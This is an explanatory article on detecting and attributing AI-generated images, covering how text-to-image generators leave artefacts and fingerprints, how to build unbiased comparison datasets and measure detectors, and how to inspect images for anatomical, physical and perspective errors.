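# Detecting generated images by their artefacts: how to find, catalogue and use the fingerprints of text-to-image models

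## How text-to-image models work and what they leave in an image

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. These models became widely known in 2021 and 2022 with DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Early images often looked odd, but current ones can pass for photographs. OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document, that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people, places and events.

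Software computes every pixel of a generated image instead of recording light from a real scene with a sensor, and the computation leaves marks. An artefact is any feature of an image that comes from the generating process and that a comparable photograph would lack. A generator is a specific version of a text-to-image model or service, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2 count as two generators.

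### From a prompt to pixels

Most current generators use latent diffusion to turn a prompt such as "a road bridge destroyed by a flood, seen from a helicopter" into an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which combines an autoencoder, a denoiser and a text encoder.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder expands the latent back into pixels. In one large generator, described in Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and stores 32 numbers at each position in the resulting grid. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has about 3.1 million values, becomes a 64 by 64 grid with about 131,000 values. The decoder has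 to produce 24 values for every one it receives, so it must supply fine detail that the latent does not hold.

The denoiser works only on latents. To train it, developers take the latent of a real picture, mix in random noise ε, and adjust the network to estimate that noise. They minimise the average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖², where zₜ is the noisy latent, t the step that sets how strong the noise is, y the picture's caption and ε̂ the network's estimate. After training on enough captioned pictures, the network can generate a latent starting from noise alone.

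Several services rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and expand a basic prompt. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese generator, describes a language model that specifies layout, attributes and physical logic before the image model starts. The bridge picture may well contain a rescue boat and a grey sky that the user never mentioned. A text encoder then converts the prompt into lists of numbers.

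Next the program fills a latent with random noise. The denoiser uses the numbers from the prompt to estimate the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats. Rombach and colleagues cite a range of 25 to 1,000 steps for the diffusion models of their day. Finally, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Model Card* (2026) still describes a gradual change from random noise to a picture that fits the prompt.

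### Where the traces arise

The choice of training pictures can give a generator visual habits, which are recurring preferences in colour, light, composition or subject, not errors. Tencent's engineers began with more than 10 billion images and discarded over half. One filter was a model that scored images using criteria the company's artists had drawn up for colour, light and shadow, and composition. A generator trained on the remaining images learns mostly from pictures those artists would have approved of.

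Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave four generators identical prompts and found consistent differences in whatever the prompts did not specify. Backgrounds from FLUX.2 tended to be warm, those from HunyuanImage 3.0 sunlit, and those from Qwen-Image dark and green. The researchers did not measure the causes of these preferences, so the link to data selection is only a reasonable guess.

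Visible errors are artefacts that a person can see and that contradict anatomy, physics, the rules of writing or common sense. In the bridge picture, the pillars might cast shadows in two directions, or a road sign might carry letters that belong to no alphabet. Such errors can occur because the training objective rewards a close estimate of the noise and has no term for geometry or spelling. Tariang, Corvi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI*, list unnatural colours and wrong perspective and shadows among the typical failures. They also judged that methods relying on such errors were already useless against the most realistic generators of the time.

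Enlarging the latent into pixels leaves periodic texture, a faint pattern that repeats at regular intervals and that a computer can measure even when the eye can't see it. A control experiment in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any diffusion. The changes appeared in much the same places as the artefact in pictures that the full model had partly repainted, which suggests that the autoencoder alone can produce it.

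The denoiser seems to leave artefacts of its own. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted the latent of a real photograph part of the way towards noise and then used Stable Diffusion to restore it. A detector's score rose steeply as the shift grew, well before the picture looked visibly different from the original. All of these pictures had gone through a decoder, so the decoder alone cannot explain the rise.

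The trace a decoder leaves can be specific to one version of that decoder. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) uses the fact that an image which has already come out of an autoencoder changes very little on a second pass through it, whereas a photograph changes more. With the generator's exact decoder, this test caught 94 to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs. With a nearly identical version of the same decoder, it caught 7 to 42%. This is why every version counts as a separate generator.

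### Generators of other designs

Before diffusion models became dominant, the leading design was the generative adversarial network (GAN). Developers train one network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves as the other does. The trained generator turns random numbers into an image in a single pass, without diffusion's stepwise refinement. It enlarges the image along the way, which leaves strong periodic patterns. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) reports these patterns for every GAN it covers. Early GAN portraits also had visible errors, such as mismatched eye colours.

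Some newer generators are part of multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one network. In an addendum to its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) stated that the image generator in ChatGPT was autoregressive, whereas its earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model. An autoregressive model produces a picture the way a language model produces a sentence, predicting each piece from the pieces before it. According to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), these pieces are typically tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary.

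HunyuanImage 3.0 is a hybrid built on a language model with over 80 billion parameters. It generates text token by token but makes images by diffusion, then uses an autoencoder to decode them into pixels. Building an image generator into a language model therefore doesn't necessarily remove the decoder or the traces it leaves.

HiDream-O1-Image has no autoencoder. Its network works on small patches of the image itself and fits the cleaned patches together. Researchers have not settled whether such pixel-space generators are harder to detect. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector separated the output of every latent-diffusion generator from real images almost perfectly, and the two generators it handled worst both work directly in pixels. But it also did very well on two GANs and on Google's Imagen 3, which has its roots in pixel-space diffusion, and nobody has yet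 tested whether working in pixels explains the difference. Images made without an autoencoder can still be traced to their source. Peng and colleagues compared four generators, including a version of HiDream-O1, and their classifier picked the right source for practically every test image.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and camera noise

A fingerprint is the stable set of artefacts that distinguishes one generator's images from those of others. These artefacts are unintended, and a provider cannot simply choose to leave them out, as it can with a watermark. A watermark is a signal that a provider adds deliberately so that it can recognise the image later. OpenAI, for example, uses SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

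The idea of a fingerprint comes from camera forensics. Manufacturing flaws make each point on a camera's sensor respond to light slightly more or less than it should, and the resulting pattern, photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU, is present in every photograph the camera takes. To extract it, an analyst filters out the visible content of a photograph, keeps what remains (the residual), and averages the residuals of many photographs. Averaging cancels out whatever varies from shot to shot and leaves the sensor's pattern. Because the signal is very weak, analysts often need dozens of images known to come from the camera, as *On the Information Leakage of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (2020) notes.

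Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied the same method to GANs. The average of two residuals was mostly noise, but by 512 residuals it was a stable, nearly periodic pattern that differed for each GAN. They then compared the residual of each new image with the fingerprints of 20 GANs and two cameras and assigned the image to the closest, which was correct about 90% of the time. The clearest exceptions were two Star-GAN networks, which share a single set of weights.

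A generator's fingerprint can lead investigators to a model but not to the person or computer that ran it, because every copy of the model leaves the same fingerprint. PRNU is specific to a single camera and differs even between two cameras of the same model. The fingerprint is therefore more like the trace of a camera model's built-in processing, which all cameras of that model share.

Camera fingerprints can also be altered or forged. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) counts them among the most reliable tools in photo forensics, but reports that the correlation between fingerprints fell by 62% on average when different software developed the same images. Tariang and colleagues warn that an attacker can replace a generator's traces with the fingerprint of a real camera.

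### What defenders ask of an image

People who need to read these traces include military and government analysts, safety teams at online platforms, and fact-checkers. DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the European Union's vera.ai project helped to fund the overview by Tariang and colleagues. OpenAI has also built an internal search system to identify pictures from its own generator, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*.

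An analyst looking at the flooded bridge first wants to know whether the image is generated or real. Answering this is called detection, and working out which generator made the image is called attribution. Attribution also makes a positive detection more credible, because a match to a known generator is a more specific finding than a score alone. An analyst who holds a collection, such as the pictures from forty suspicious accounts, will also want to know whether the new image belongs with others on file, which can be useful even when the generator has no name yet.

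Marra and colleagues met a case of this last kind in 2018, in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Entrants had to sort 1,000 images into real and GAN-made. The team used fingerprints to find that a large group of the images, all 1,024 pixels square, came from the same GAN. When they added this knowledge to an ordinary detector, its results were nearly perfect.

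### How to measure a detector

Suppose an analyst tries a detector on 1,000 generated images and 1,000 real photographs, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as generated | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real photographs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of generated images the detector flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of real images it flags, here 5%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 1,850 out of 2,000, or 92.5%.

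Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of images. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures are generated, the same detector will flag about 90 of them, along with 495 real photographs. Its accuracy rises to 95%, even though roughly five of every six images it flags are real. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. It is safer to compare detectors by the share of generated images they catch and the share of real photographs they wrongly flag, because these rates do not change with the mix.

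Most detectors give each image a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as generated. A lower threshold catches more generated images but also wrongly flags more real ones, so the true and false positive rates both depend on it. The AUC (the area under the curve of true against false positive rates across all thresholds) summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

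A detector with a high AUC still needs a good threshold. Tariang and colleagues describe a detector trained on images from one GAN. A threshold of zero cleanly separated that GAN's images from real ones, but images from Adobe's Firefly, which was not part of the training, needed a lower threshold. Pandey sets the threshold using only real photographs, so that 5% of them are flagged, and then reports the true positive rate at that threshold. This suits defenders because they can collect real photographs without knowing which generator they will face next.

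Accuracy is the usual measure of attribution, but it means little without the number of candidate generators. Random guessing is right 25% of the time among four equally common generators and 50% of the time between two. Peng and colleagues showed 69 people sample images from two generators and asked them to sort ten new images by source. The participants averaged 62.61% accuracy, while a standard image classifier averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of generators.

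## Collecting comparable images from each generator

An analyst can recognise a generator's fingerprint only by comparing its images with images from other generators and with real photographs. The comparison is fair if the images differ in their source and in as little else as possible. A classifier, a program trained to sort images into groups, relies on whatever separates the groups most easily. If all the photographs are JPEG files and all the generated images are PNG files, the classifier can separate them by file format alone, without learning anything about the generator's artefacts.

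### Building the collection

Collection starts with a list of generators and their exact versions, including derivatives. Bertazzini, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, averaged the noise in images from 25 generators and found notable differences between Stable Diffusion XL and its derivative Juggernaut XL, which users had trained further.

Generating the images is safer than gathering them from social media, because their origin is then known. In *OpenFake*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 2,000 images posted around the 2025 Canadian federal election and labelled 163 as deepfakes. They acknowledge that they may have discarded some of the hardest cases.

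Every generator then gets the same prompts. Otherwise one might supply mostly portraits and another mostly landscapes, and a classifier could tell them apart by subject. One-word prompts tend to give poor pictures, so Bertazzini and colleagues had a language model expand labels such as "rabbit" into full descriptions, which raised an automatic quality score for all 25 generators. For most defenders, captions of real photographs are a better starting point, because each prompt then comes with a photograph of the same subject. Someone should also check that the images match the prompts. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) found that HunyuanImage 3.0 sometimes drew bulls when they asked for bullfrogs, so they had to reword those prompts.

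The settings need as much care as the prompts. They include the number of denoising steps, the guidance scale (how strongly the prompt steers the image), the resolution, the numerical precision of the weights, and the seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. Bertazzini and colleagues kept each generator's defaults, assuming that most users do the same, and stored the prompt and seed with every image. Nobody knows how much the defaults contribute to a fingerprint. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, could not separate the effect of a model's weights from that of its settings. A collection should therefore include some images made with other settings. A closed service may hide most of these controls, but the analyst can still record the date, the options chosen and any rewritten prompt that the service displays.

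Analysts should keep every file exactly as the generator delivered it and alter only copies. The files may still come in different formats. For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) saved their generated images as PNGs, but Adobe's Firefly website offered only JPEG downloads. Terms of use can also restrict how the images are released. Several closed providers attach non-compete clauses to their images, so Livernoche and colleagues released those parts of their collection under a non-commercial licence.

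The real photographs should resemble the pictures that the defender has to judge. *GDD* (2026), a collection for people who check satellite images, takes its real images from existing satellite datasets and compares them with the output of eight recent generators. Photographs from before the public release of diffusion models are also useful, because few of them are likely to be generated. Livernoche and colleagues took theirs from LAION-400M, a large index of web images dating mostly from 2014 to 2021.

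Finally, the analyst sets some images aside for testing. A photograph and the images generated from its caption should go in the same set, training or test, or the test set may contain near-copies of training images. It also helps to hold back one whole generator, as Khan and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, to test the classifier on a source it wasn't trained on.

### When a classifier learns the file format

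JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail in small blocks of the image, which can leave a faint grid. A quality factor of up to 100 sets how much detail it keeps. PNG preserves every pixel. Most photographs on the web are JPEGs, but researchers usually save generated images as PNGs. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six well-known collections, all with this mismatch in some form.

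They measured its effect on GenImage, a 2023 collection that pairs the output of eight generators with photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. When they saved the test images as JPEGs at quality 95, a change that few people would notice, detectors trained on GenImage averaged 53.9% accuracy, close to guessing, because they now mistook generated images for photographs. This result alone didn't explain the mistakes, since compression might have destroyed the genuine traces.

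Real portraits stored as PNGs have no generator traces for compression to destroy. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80% of a set of these portraits as real. After JPEG compression, it classified 95% of them as real at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60. Compression alone had made the detector more likely to classify the portraits as real.

This finding led Sinitsa and Fried to re-examine their own method. *Deep Image Fingerprint* (2023) had started from an experiment in which they trained a small image-generating network to produce a plain grey picture. The network never quite succeeded, because the steps that enlarge the image and the way the network handles the image's edges left a regular pattern.

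They then used this flaw to extract fingerprints by training such a network until its output, the fingerprint F, correlated strongly with the residuals of one generator's images and weakly with those of real photographs. For a new image, they computed the correlation ρ between its residual and F, and compared it with the average correlation for generated images, μ_g, and for real ones, μ_r. The image counts as generated if |ρ − μ_g| < |ρ − μ_r|. With 1,024 training images, the method had an average accuracy of 92.8% over six generators.

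The real photographs in that test were JPEGs, and the generated images had not gone through the same compression. In June 2024 Sinitsa and Fried repeated the test with the generated images compressed at quality 85, the median for their photographs. Average accuracy (%) changed as follows:

| Method | Original test | Generated images also compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Image Fingerprint | 92.8 | 77.4 |
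| Standard network, same 1,024 training images | 83.7 | 82.1 |
| Detector pre-trained on 720,000 images, then adjusted on the same 1,024 | 97.0 | 93.8 |

Sinitsa and Fried's method did worse on average than both competitors in the new results, though they describe it as on par. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 76.9%. The method may have relied on the missing JPEG traces, but compression also damages the fine detail that contains the fingerprint, and this test cannot separate these two possible causes.

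The detector probably did learn some of the generator's own artefacts, not only traces of JPEG compression. In an earlier experiment, a fingerprint learned from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on fine-tuned relatives of that model, but not on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers had trained from scratch. A detector that relied only on JPEG traces would have accepted images from all of these models.

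Some detectors are more sensitive than others. Bertazzini and colleagues tested four published detectors on their own collection, in which the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones PNGs. After they compressed the generated images at quality 96, the accuracy of DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image, fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The accuracy of two others barely changed, and that of the fourth fell slightly. But DIRE's accuracy did not fall steadily with stronger compression, and in a separate test it reached 0.98 at quality 70, so the loss of a shortcut is only part of the explanation.

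### Size and subject

Image size can mislead a classifier in much the same way. The generators in GenImage produce square images 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels wide, whereas most of the photographs measure around 450 by 450 pixels. Many detectors first resize every image to a fixed size, which leaves traces that vary with the amount of resizing. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images, for example, was accurate on most photographs but not on very small ones.

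They then retrained detectors on a subset of GenImage in which all images had JPEG quality 96, photographs measured 450 to 550 pixels on each side, and each subject had equal numbers of real and generated images. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one standard network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on Wukong, a generator with the same output size, which suggests that the shared size had inflated the earlier score.

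The evidence on subject matter is weaker. Grommelt and colleagues suspect that a detector could learn the difference in style between ImageNet photographs and the LAION pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, and they warn that it could also learn a provider's watermark. Park and Owens trained detectors with real photographs that either did or did not match the captions behind the generated images, and matching made only a marginal difference. But their training set was very large and varied, and a defender with a thousand images has much less variety to dilute an accidental pattern. Matching captions takes little effort, so it is still worth doing in a small collection.

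### Checks that expose the fault

The simplest check is to train a basic classifier on only file type, width, height and JPEG quality. If it can separate the groups, an image classifier may exploit the same differences, and the collection needs repair.

The standard fix is to recompress every image in the same way, but this compresses existing JPEGs a second time and PNGs only once, and the second compression leaves its own traces. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this in training by selecting photographs already at JPEG quality 96 and compressing only the generated images to match. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a similar correction to make a small "unbiased" version of GenImage with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. It also includes tests on Synthbuster, where neither the real nor the generated images have been JPEG-compressed.

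Researchers can check a finished detector by saving uncompressed photographs at lower and lower quality and scoring each version. If the scores move towards "real" as quality falls, the detector has learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. Researchers can also report results separately for each kind of file, as *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does for compressed and uncompressed sets of photographs. Breaking results down by image size shows whether a detector does worse on photographs the size of its generated training images.

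To test whether the captions' subject matter affects the classifier, the analyst can replace the matched photographs with others on different subjects and train again. A large change in accuracy means that it does. As a control, the analyst can randomly split one generator's images into two groups with invented labels. No classifier should be able to tell these groups apart in held-out images, so accuracy clearly above 50% points to a mistake in the procedure, such as copies of the same picture in both the training and held-out sets.

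### How the main collections compare

GenImage is now mainly of historical interest because its newest generator dates from 2023, but many published detectors still depend on it. Later collections fix some of its weaknesses but add new ones.

| Collection | Contents | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage (2023) | About 1.3 million images each from ImageNet and from 8 generators | Subject labels | File format, image size |
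| Community Forensics (2024) | 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, with as many photographs | Original format, where possible | Prompts and settings, which differ between generators |
| DRAGON (2025) | 2.6 million images from 25 generators, 1.3 million photographs | Prompts, default settings, recorded seeds | File format of real and generated images; no closed generators |
| OpenFake (2025) | 963,000 images from open and closed generators, 3 million photographs | Captions, approximate image size | Generation settings, compression history of the photographs |
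| MS COCOAI (2026) | 16,000 photographs, 80,000 images from 5 generators | One caption for each photograph and its five generated counterparts | File format; altered copies exist only for generated images |
| GenSyn10 (2026) | 60,000 images from 3 generators, plus a fourth held back | Prompt templates, seeds, final size | How the real images were shrunk, numerical precision |

Community Forensics covers thousands of generators, with only a few hundred images from most of them. Park and Owens downloaded 4,763 models from a public sharing site and took about 400 images from each. They then added 19 models of other designs, taking tens of thousands of images each from several of these. With the training set fixed at 100,000 images, detection improved as they drew the images from more generators, and began to level off at around 1,000 generators. However, most of the models derive from Stable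 Diffusion, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number.

DRAGON is the best choice for comparing open generators because it uses the same prompts and file format for all 25. To use it for separating real from generated images, a researcher first needs to compress its PNG files to match the photographs. It comes in five nested sizes, from 10 to 100,000 training images per generator, so researchers can measure how many images a method needs. The dataset over-represents Stable Diffusion XL and its derivatives.

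Livernoche and colleagues generated most of OpenFake themselves from captions of real photographs and took only the images of the held-out generators from the public web, although Livne and colleagues describe the dataset as collected in the wild. Its subjects, faces and newsworthy events, are close to what fact-checkers see. A network trained on OpenFake detected 86.5% of the 163 deepfakes from the Canadian election, compared with 4.3% for the same network trained on GenImage. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to any single difference.

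*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (Roy, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes MS COCOAI, the set with the tidiest pairing of photographs and generated images. It has 96,000 images. Each of its 16,000 human-written captions has one photograph and one image from each of five generators, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. The researchers also made flipped, darkened, noisy and compressed copies of the generated images, but not of the photographs. Anyone who trains on these copies should alter the photographs in the same ways, or the classifier may learn to treat noise as a sign that an image was generated.

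Of the six, GenSyn10 covers the most recent generators, and Khan and colleagues derived every seed from the prompt and the generator's name so that others can repeat the process. But they shrank the generated images from 512 to 32 pixels on each side, which removes most of the fine texture. Their real images come from CIFAR-10, an older set of tiny photographs that were not shrunk the same way, so a detector could learn to recognise the shrinking method. Testing on the held-out generator would not reveal this, because its images were shrunk with that method too. Khan and colleagues also ran two of the generators at 4-bit precision and the third at 16-bit, which may add another difference between their images.

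### A sampling plan for one new generator

Even the newest generator in GenSyn10 is a year old, so defenders will need to collect images from newer generators themselves. Suppose an office that checks pictures of disasters wants to add a newly released generator to its collection. The numbers below are illustrative and sized for a small team.

The analyst picks 1,000 press photographs of floods, fires and damaged buildings, all taken before 2022 and close to the generator's usual output size. A captioning model describes each photograph, and the analyst uses the descriptions as prompts. The analyst also gives these 1,000 prompts to any generator already in the collection that has not yet received them.

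| Part | How the analyst makes it | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 originals, kept unchanged | 1,000 |
| Standard images | 1,000 prompts, default settings, one image each | 1,000 |
| Repeats | 20 test prompts with 5 new seeds each | 100 |
| Changed settings | 50 test prompts with 4 different settings each | 200 |
| Matched copies | One JPEG of each of the 1,300 generated images | 1,300 |
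| Degraded copies | 3 versions of each photograph and standard image in the test set | 1,800 |
| Total | | 5,400 |

Of the 1,000 pairs of photograph and standard image, 600 go to training, 100 to validation (choosing thresholds and other options) and 300 to the final test. Livne and colleagues used a similar split of 750, 250 and 400 images per generator, and attributed more than nine in ten images correctly even with 75 for training. If the generator is expensive to use, the training set is therefore the first one to reduce.

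Repeating a prompt with only the seed changed shows how much images vary by chance. To see the effect of settings, the analyst keeps the prompt and seed of the standard image and changes one setting at a time, such as halving the steps, strengthening the guidance, or using a different sampling method or aspect ratio. A closed service might instead offer a lower quality level or a mode that rewrites the prompt. The analyst leaves the images made with changed settings out of training and uses them to test whether a fingerprint learned from the defaults still works.

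To make the matched copies, the analyst estimates each photograph's JPEG quality from the compression tables in its file and saves the generated counterpart once at that quality. The program crops both images to the same dimensions when it opens them, so the photograph doesn't have to be saved again. The analyst then makes degraded versions of the photographs and the matched copies to imitate what happens to pictures online. One version is saved at quality 75, one at quality 50, and one is reduced to half size and then saved at quality 75. Since the photographs and matched copies have each been compressed once before this step, the degraded versions of both have gone through the same number of compressions.

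Generating images with an open model rarely takes too long. Bertazzini and colleagues needed from less than one second to just over 30 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, depending on the generator. At 30 seconds each, 1,300 images take just under 11 hours.

The number of test photographs limits how precisely the office can estimate the false alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of 300 photographs, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Even if it flags none, the true rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A platform that checks millions of uploads needs a much tighter estimate, so it should set aside many thousands of real photographs for testing.

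## Inspecting an image for visible errors

An inspector can look for errors in a picture without a reference collection, then show and explain them to others. Knowing where to look is the hard part. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) sorted the flaws in generated pictures of people into five classes, drawing on research papers, published guides, online forums and their own attempts to make convincing images.

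| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical implausibility | Unlikely body parts or proportions | A hand with an extra finger |
| Stylistic artefact | A finish that looks artificial or changes within the image | Waxy skin |
| Functional implausibility | Objects that could not work, odd ways of using them, faulty writing | A guitar with slack strings |
| Violation of physics | Impossible shadows, reflections or perspective | A mirror image that faces the wrong way |
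| Sociocultural implausibility | Scenes or details that clash with custom or history | Soldiers of one unit with different flags on their uniforms |

Some of the stylistic class, such as a cinematic look, consists of visual habits and not errors.

### An order of inspection

An inspection can begin with the context of an image. AI Forensics' *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery*, a manual for fact-checkers and ordinary users updated in March 2026, starts with platform labels, captions, hashtags and the history of the account. A missing label is little evidence that an image is real, because the organisation's investigations found that at least half of the AI content on platforms such as TikTok had none. Old posts can be more useful, because if the account has used generators for years, its early images may contain errors that its recent ones don't.

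**The whole scene.** Before zooming in, the inspector looks at the full picture, notes what it is supposed to show, and checks whether sharpness, lighting and texture are consistent across it. A figure may look cut out of another photograph, or one patch may be much blurrier than its surroundings.

When an image shows people, the inspector counts fingers but also follows each arm from shoulder to hand, because limbs can merge in a group, and compares the sizes of heads and hands. The inspector then checks teeth, ears, eyes and hairlines. If the image shows a known person, the inspector can compare moles, scars and the shape of the ears with dated photographs. AI Forensics has found that generators tend to make public figures look younger than they are.

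**Objects and how they work.** For every object, the inspector asks what holds it up, how its parts connect and whether anyone could use it. AI Forensics gives the example of a red tray hanging in the air with no hand under it. Kamali and colleagues describe a picture of a tennis player whose body and style show no obvious fault, but whose racket is lopsided and has slack strings. Only 54% of answers identified it as generated. Someone who knows the equipment should do this step if possible. For example, an engineer should check a picture of a damaged pumping station.

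Small text in the background deserves as much attention as the main sign. In one of AI Forensics' examples, the Adidas logo on a shirt has an "o" in place of the first "a", and in another the numbers on a telephone dial are out of order. Generators now render text much better than they did, so the inspector should also check the content of the text. For example, a correctly spelled road sign can name a town far from the supposed location.

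**Light and geometry.** The inspector looks for objects without shadows, shadows with the wrong shape and reflections that do not match the scene. Where the picture has straight edges or clear shadows, drawing lines on it to check the geometry is more reliable than judging by eye.

**Plausibility in place and culture.** Uniforms, flags, clothing and behaviour should suit the place and date. Kamali and colleagues include an image of two Japanese businessmen hugging in a professional setting, which is unusual but possible. This is the weakest class of evidence, because people often photograph and share events precisely because they are unusual.

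For each suspected error, the inspector records its position and the most likely innocent explanation. AI Forensics advises looking for more than one sign before concluding that an image is probably generated. The signs should also have separate causes, because heavy compression alone can smear lettering and make skin look smooth.

### Testing geometry with drawn lines

*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) starts from the rule that a point at position (X, Y, Z) in front of a camera appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where Z is the distance and f the focal length. If a straight edge runs away from the camera in the direction (a, b, c), its image approaches the point (fa/c, fb/c). This point depends only on the edge's direction, so all edges parallel to it have the same vanishing point. If c is zero, the edges do not recede and stay parallel in the image.

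To test a room, the inspector picks edges that must be parallel in reality, such as the joints between floor tiles, and extends them, beyond the frame if necessary. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so the test needs at least three. A program can then find the point v that lies closest to all of them by minimising

E(v) = Σ (nᵢ · (v − pᵢ))²,

where pᵢ is any point on line i and nᵢ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Each term is the squared distance from v to one line. The solution is v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ. If every line passes within a few pixels of v, the edges are consistent. Small misses can come from careless drawing or a slightly distorting lens, while a large miss suggests that the scene is physically impossible.

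Edges that run in different directions have different vanishing points, so a real photograph of a street corner can have two. AI Forensics wrongly treats more than one vanishing point as a warning sign. In correct perspective, the vanishing points of all lines on one plane, or on parallel planes, lie on a single straight line, which for level surfaces is the horizon. The edges of a level table must therefore point to the same horizon as the floor tiles, even if the table stands at an angle to them.

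Farid applied this to 25 kitchens made with DALL·E 2. The floor tiles were correct to within a few pixels, but the counter edges were inconsistent with the floor in every kitchen.

The shadow test uses the same construction. A point on an object, its shadow and the light source lie on one straight line, so the inspector draws a line from each shadow point through the matching point on the object. If the sun is in front of the camera, the lines should all meet at the sun's position in the image. If the sun is behind the camera, they meet in the lower half of the image plane, and the inspector must extend each line from the object through its shadow. If the light is directly above or below the camera, the lines are parallel. A picture fails the test only if its lines fit none of these cases.

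It's often unclear which part of an object cast a given part of its shadow. Forensic Focus' *How To Reveal AI-Generated Images By Checking Shadows And Reflections* shows how to handle this in a commercial program. The user marks two outer limits for the matching point, which produces a wedge instead of a line. The wedges from all the shadows should share a common area.

Shadows don't have to be parallel in the picture. AI Forensics requires all shadows from a single sun to face the same way, but perspective makes the shadows of a row of fence posts fan out when the sun is low and ahead. Slopes and steps bend them further. Lines joining parts of objects to the matching parts of their shadows still meet at one point, whatever surface the shadows fall on.

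To check a reflection, the inspector draws lines from points on an object to the same points in its mirror image. These lines are parallel in the real scene, because each is perpendicular to the mirror, so they share a vanishing point in the photograph. American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* explains that the rule holds for any flat reflecting surface, including windows and polished tabletops. It does not hold for a curved car door or rippled water.

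Several conditions make these tests invalid or unreliable:

- Several lamps light the scene, or one long strip of light does. The shadow test needs a single dominant source.
- The lens bends straight lines, and nobody has corrected the distortion.
- The objects have no distinct corners or tips, so the inspector has to guess the matching points.
- The lines are almost parallel. If two lines cross at an angle of one degree, moving one of them sideways by a single pixel shifts the crossing by about 57 pixels.

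Failing a test doesn't prove that a generator made the image. Farid's *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* originally targeted edited photographs, such as those where someone had inserted a person and a shadow. Conversely, conventional computer graphics pass because the software models the scene in three dimensions.

It is unclear how often current generators make perspective errors. In 2022, Farid found inconsistent shadows in all 25 of his DALL·E 2 pictures of cubes on a sunny pavement, and obviously wrong reflections in 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur at a mirror. He suspected that larger models might eventually learn correct perspective. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) describes him still using vanishing points, on an image of four kneeling people, but an error rate can't be estimated from one example.

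### False alarms on real photographs

Real photographs can look wrong too. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, viewers misjudged about a quarter of the real photographs, and only 28% of answers were correct for the most misleading one. On average, participants began by calling 63% of the images fake, but this tendency weakened after a few pictures. Politicians can exploit this suspicion. In 2024 Donald Trump wrongly claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at Kamala Harris's Detroit event was AI-generated.

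Kamali and colleagues name fisheye lenses and retouched portraits as sources of confusion. Inspectors are likely to meet several others.

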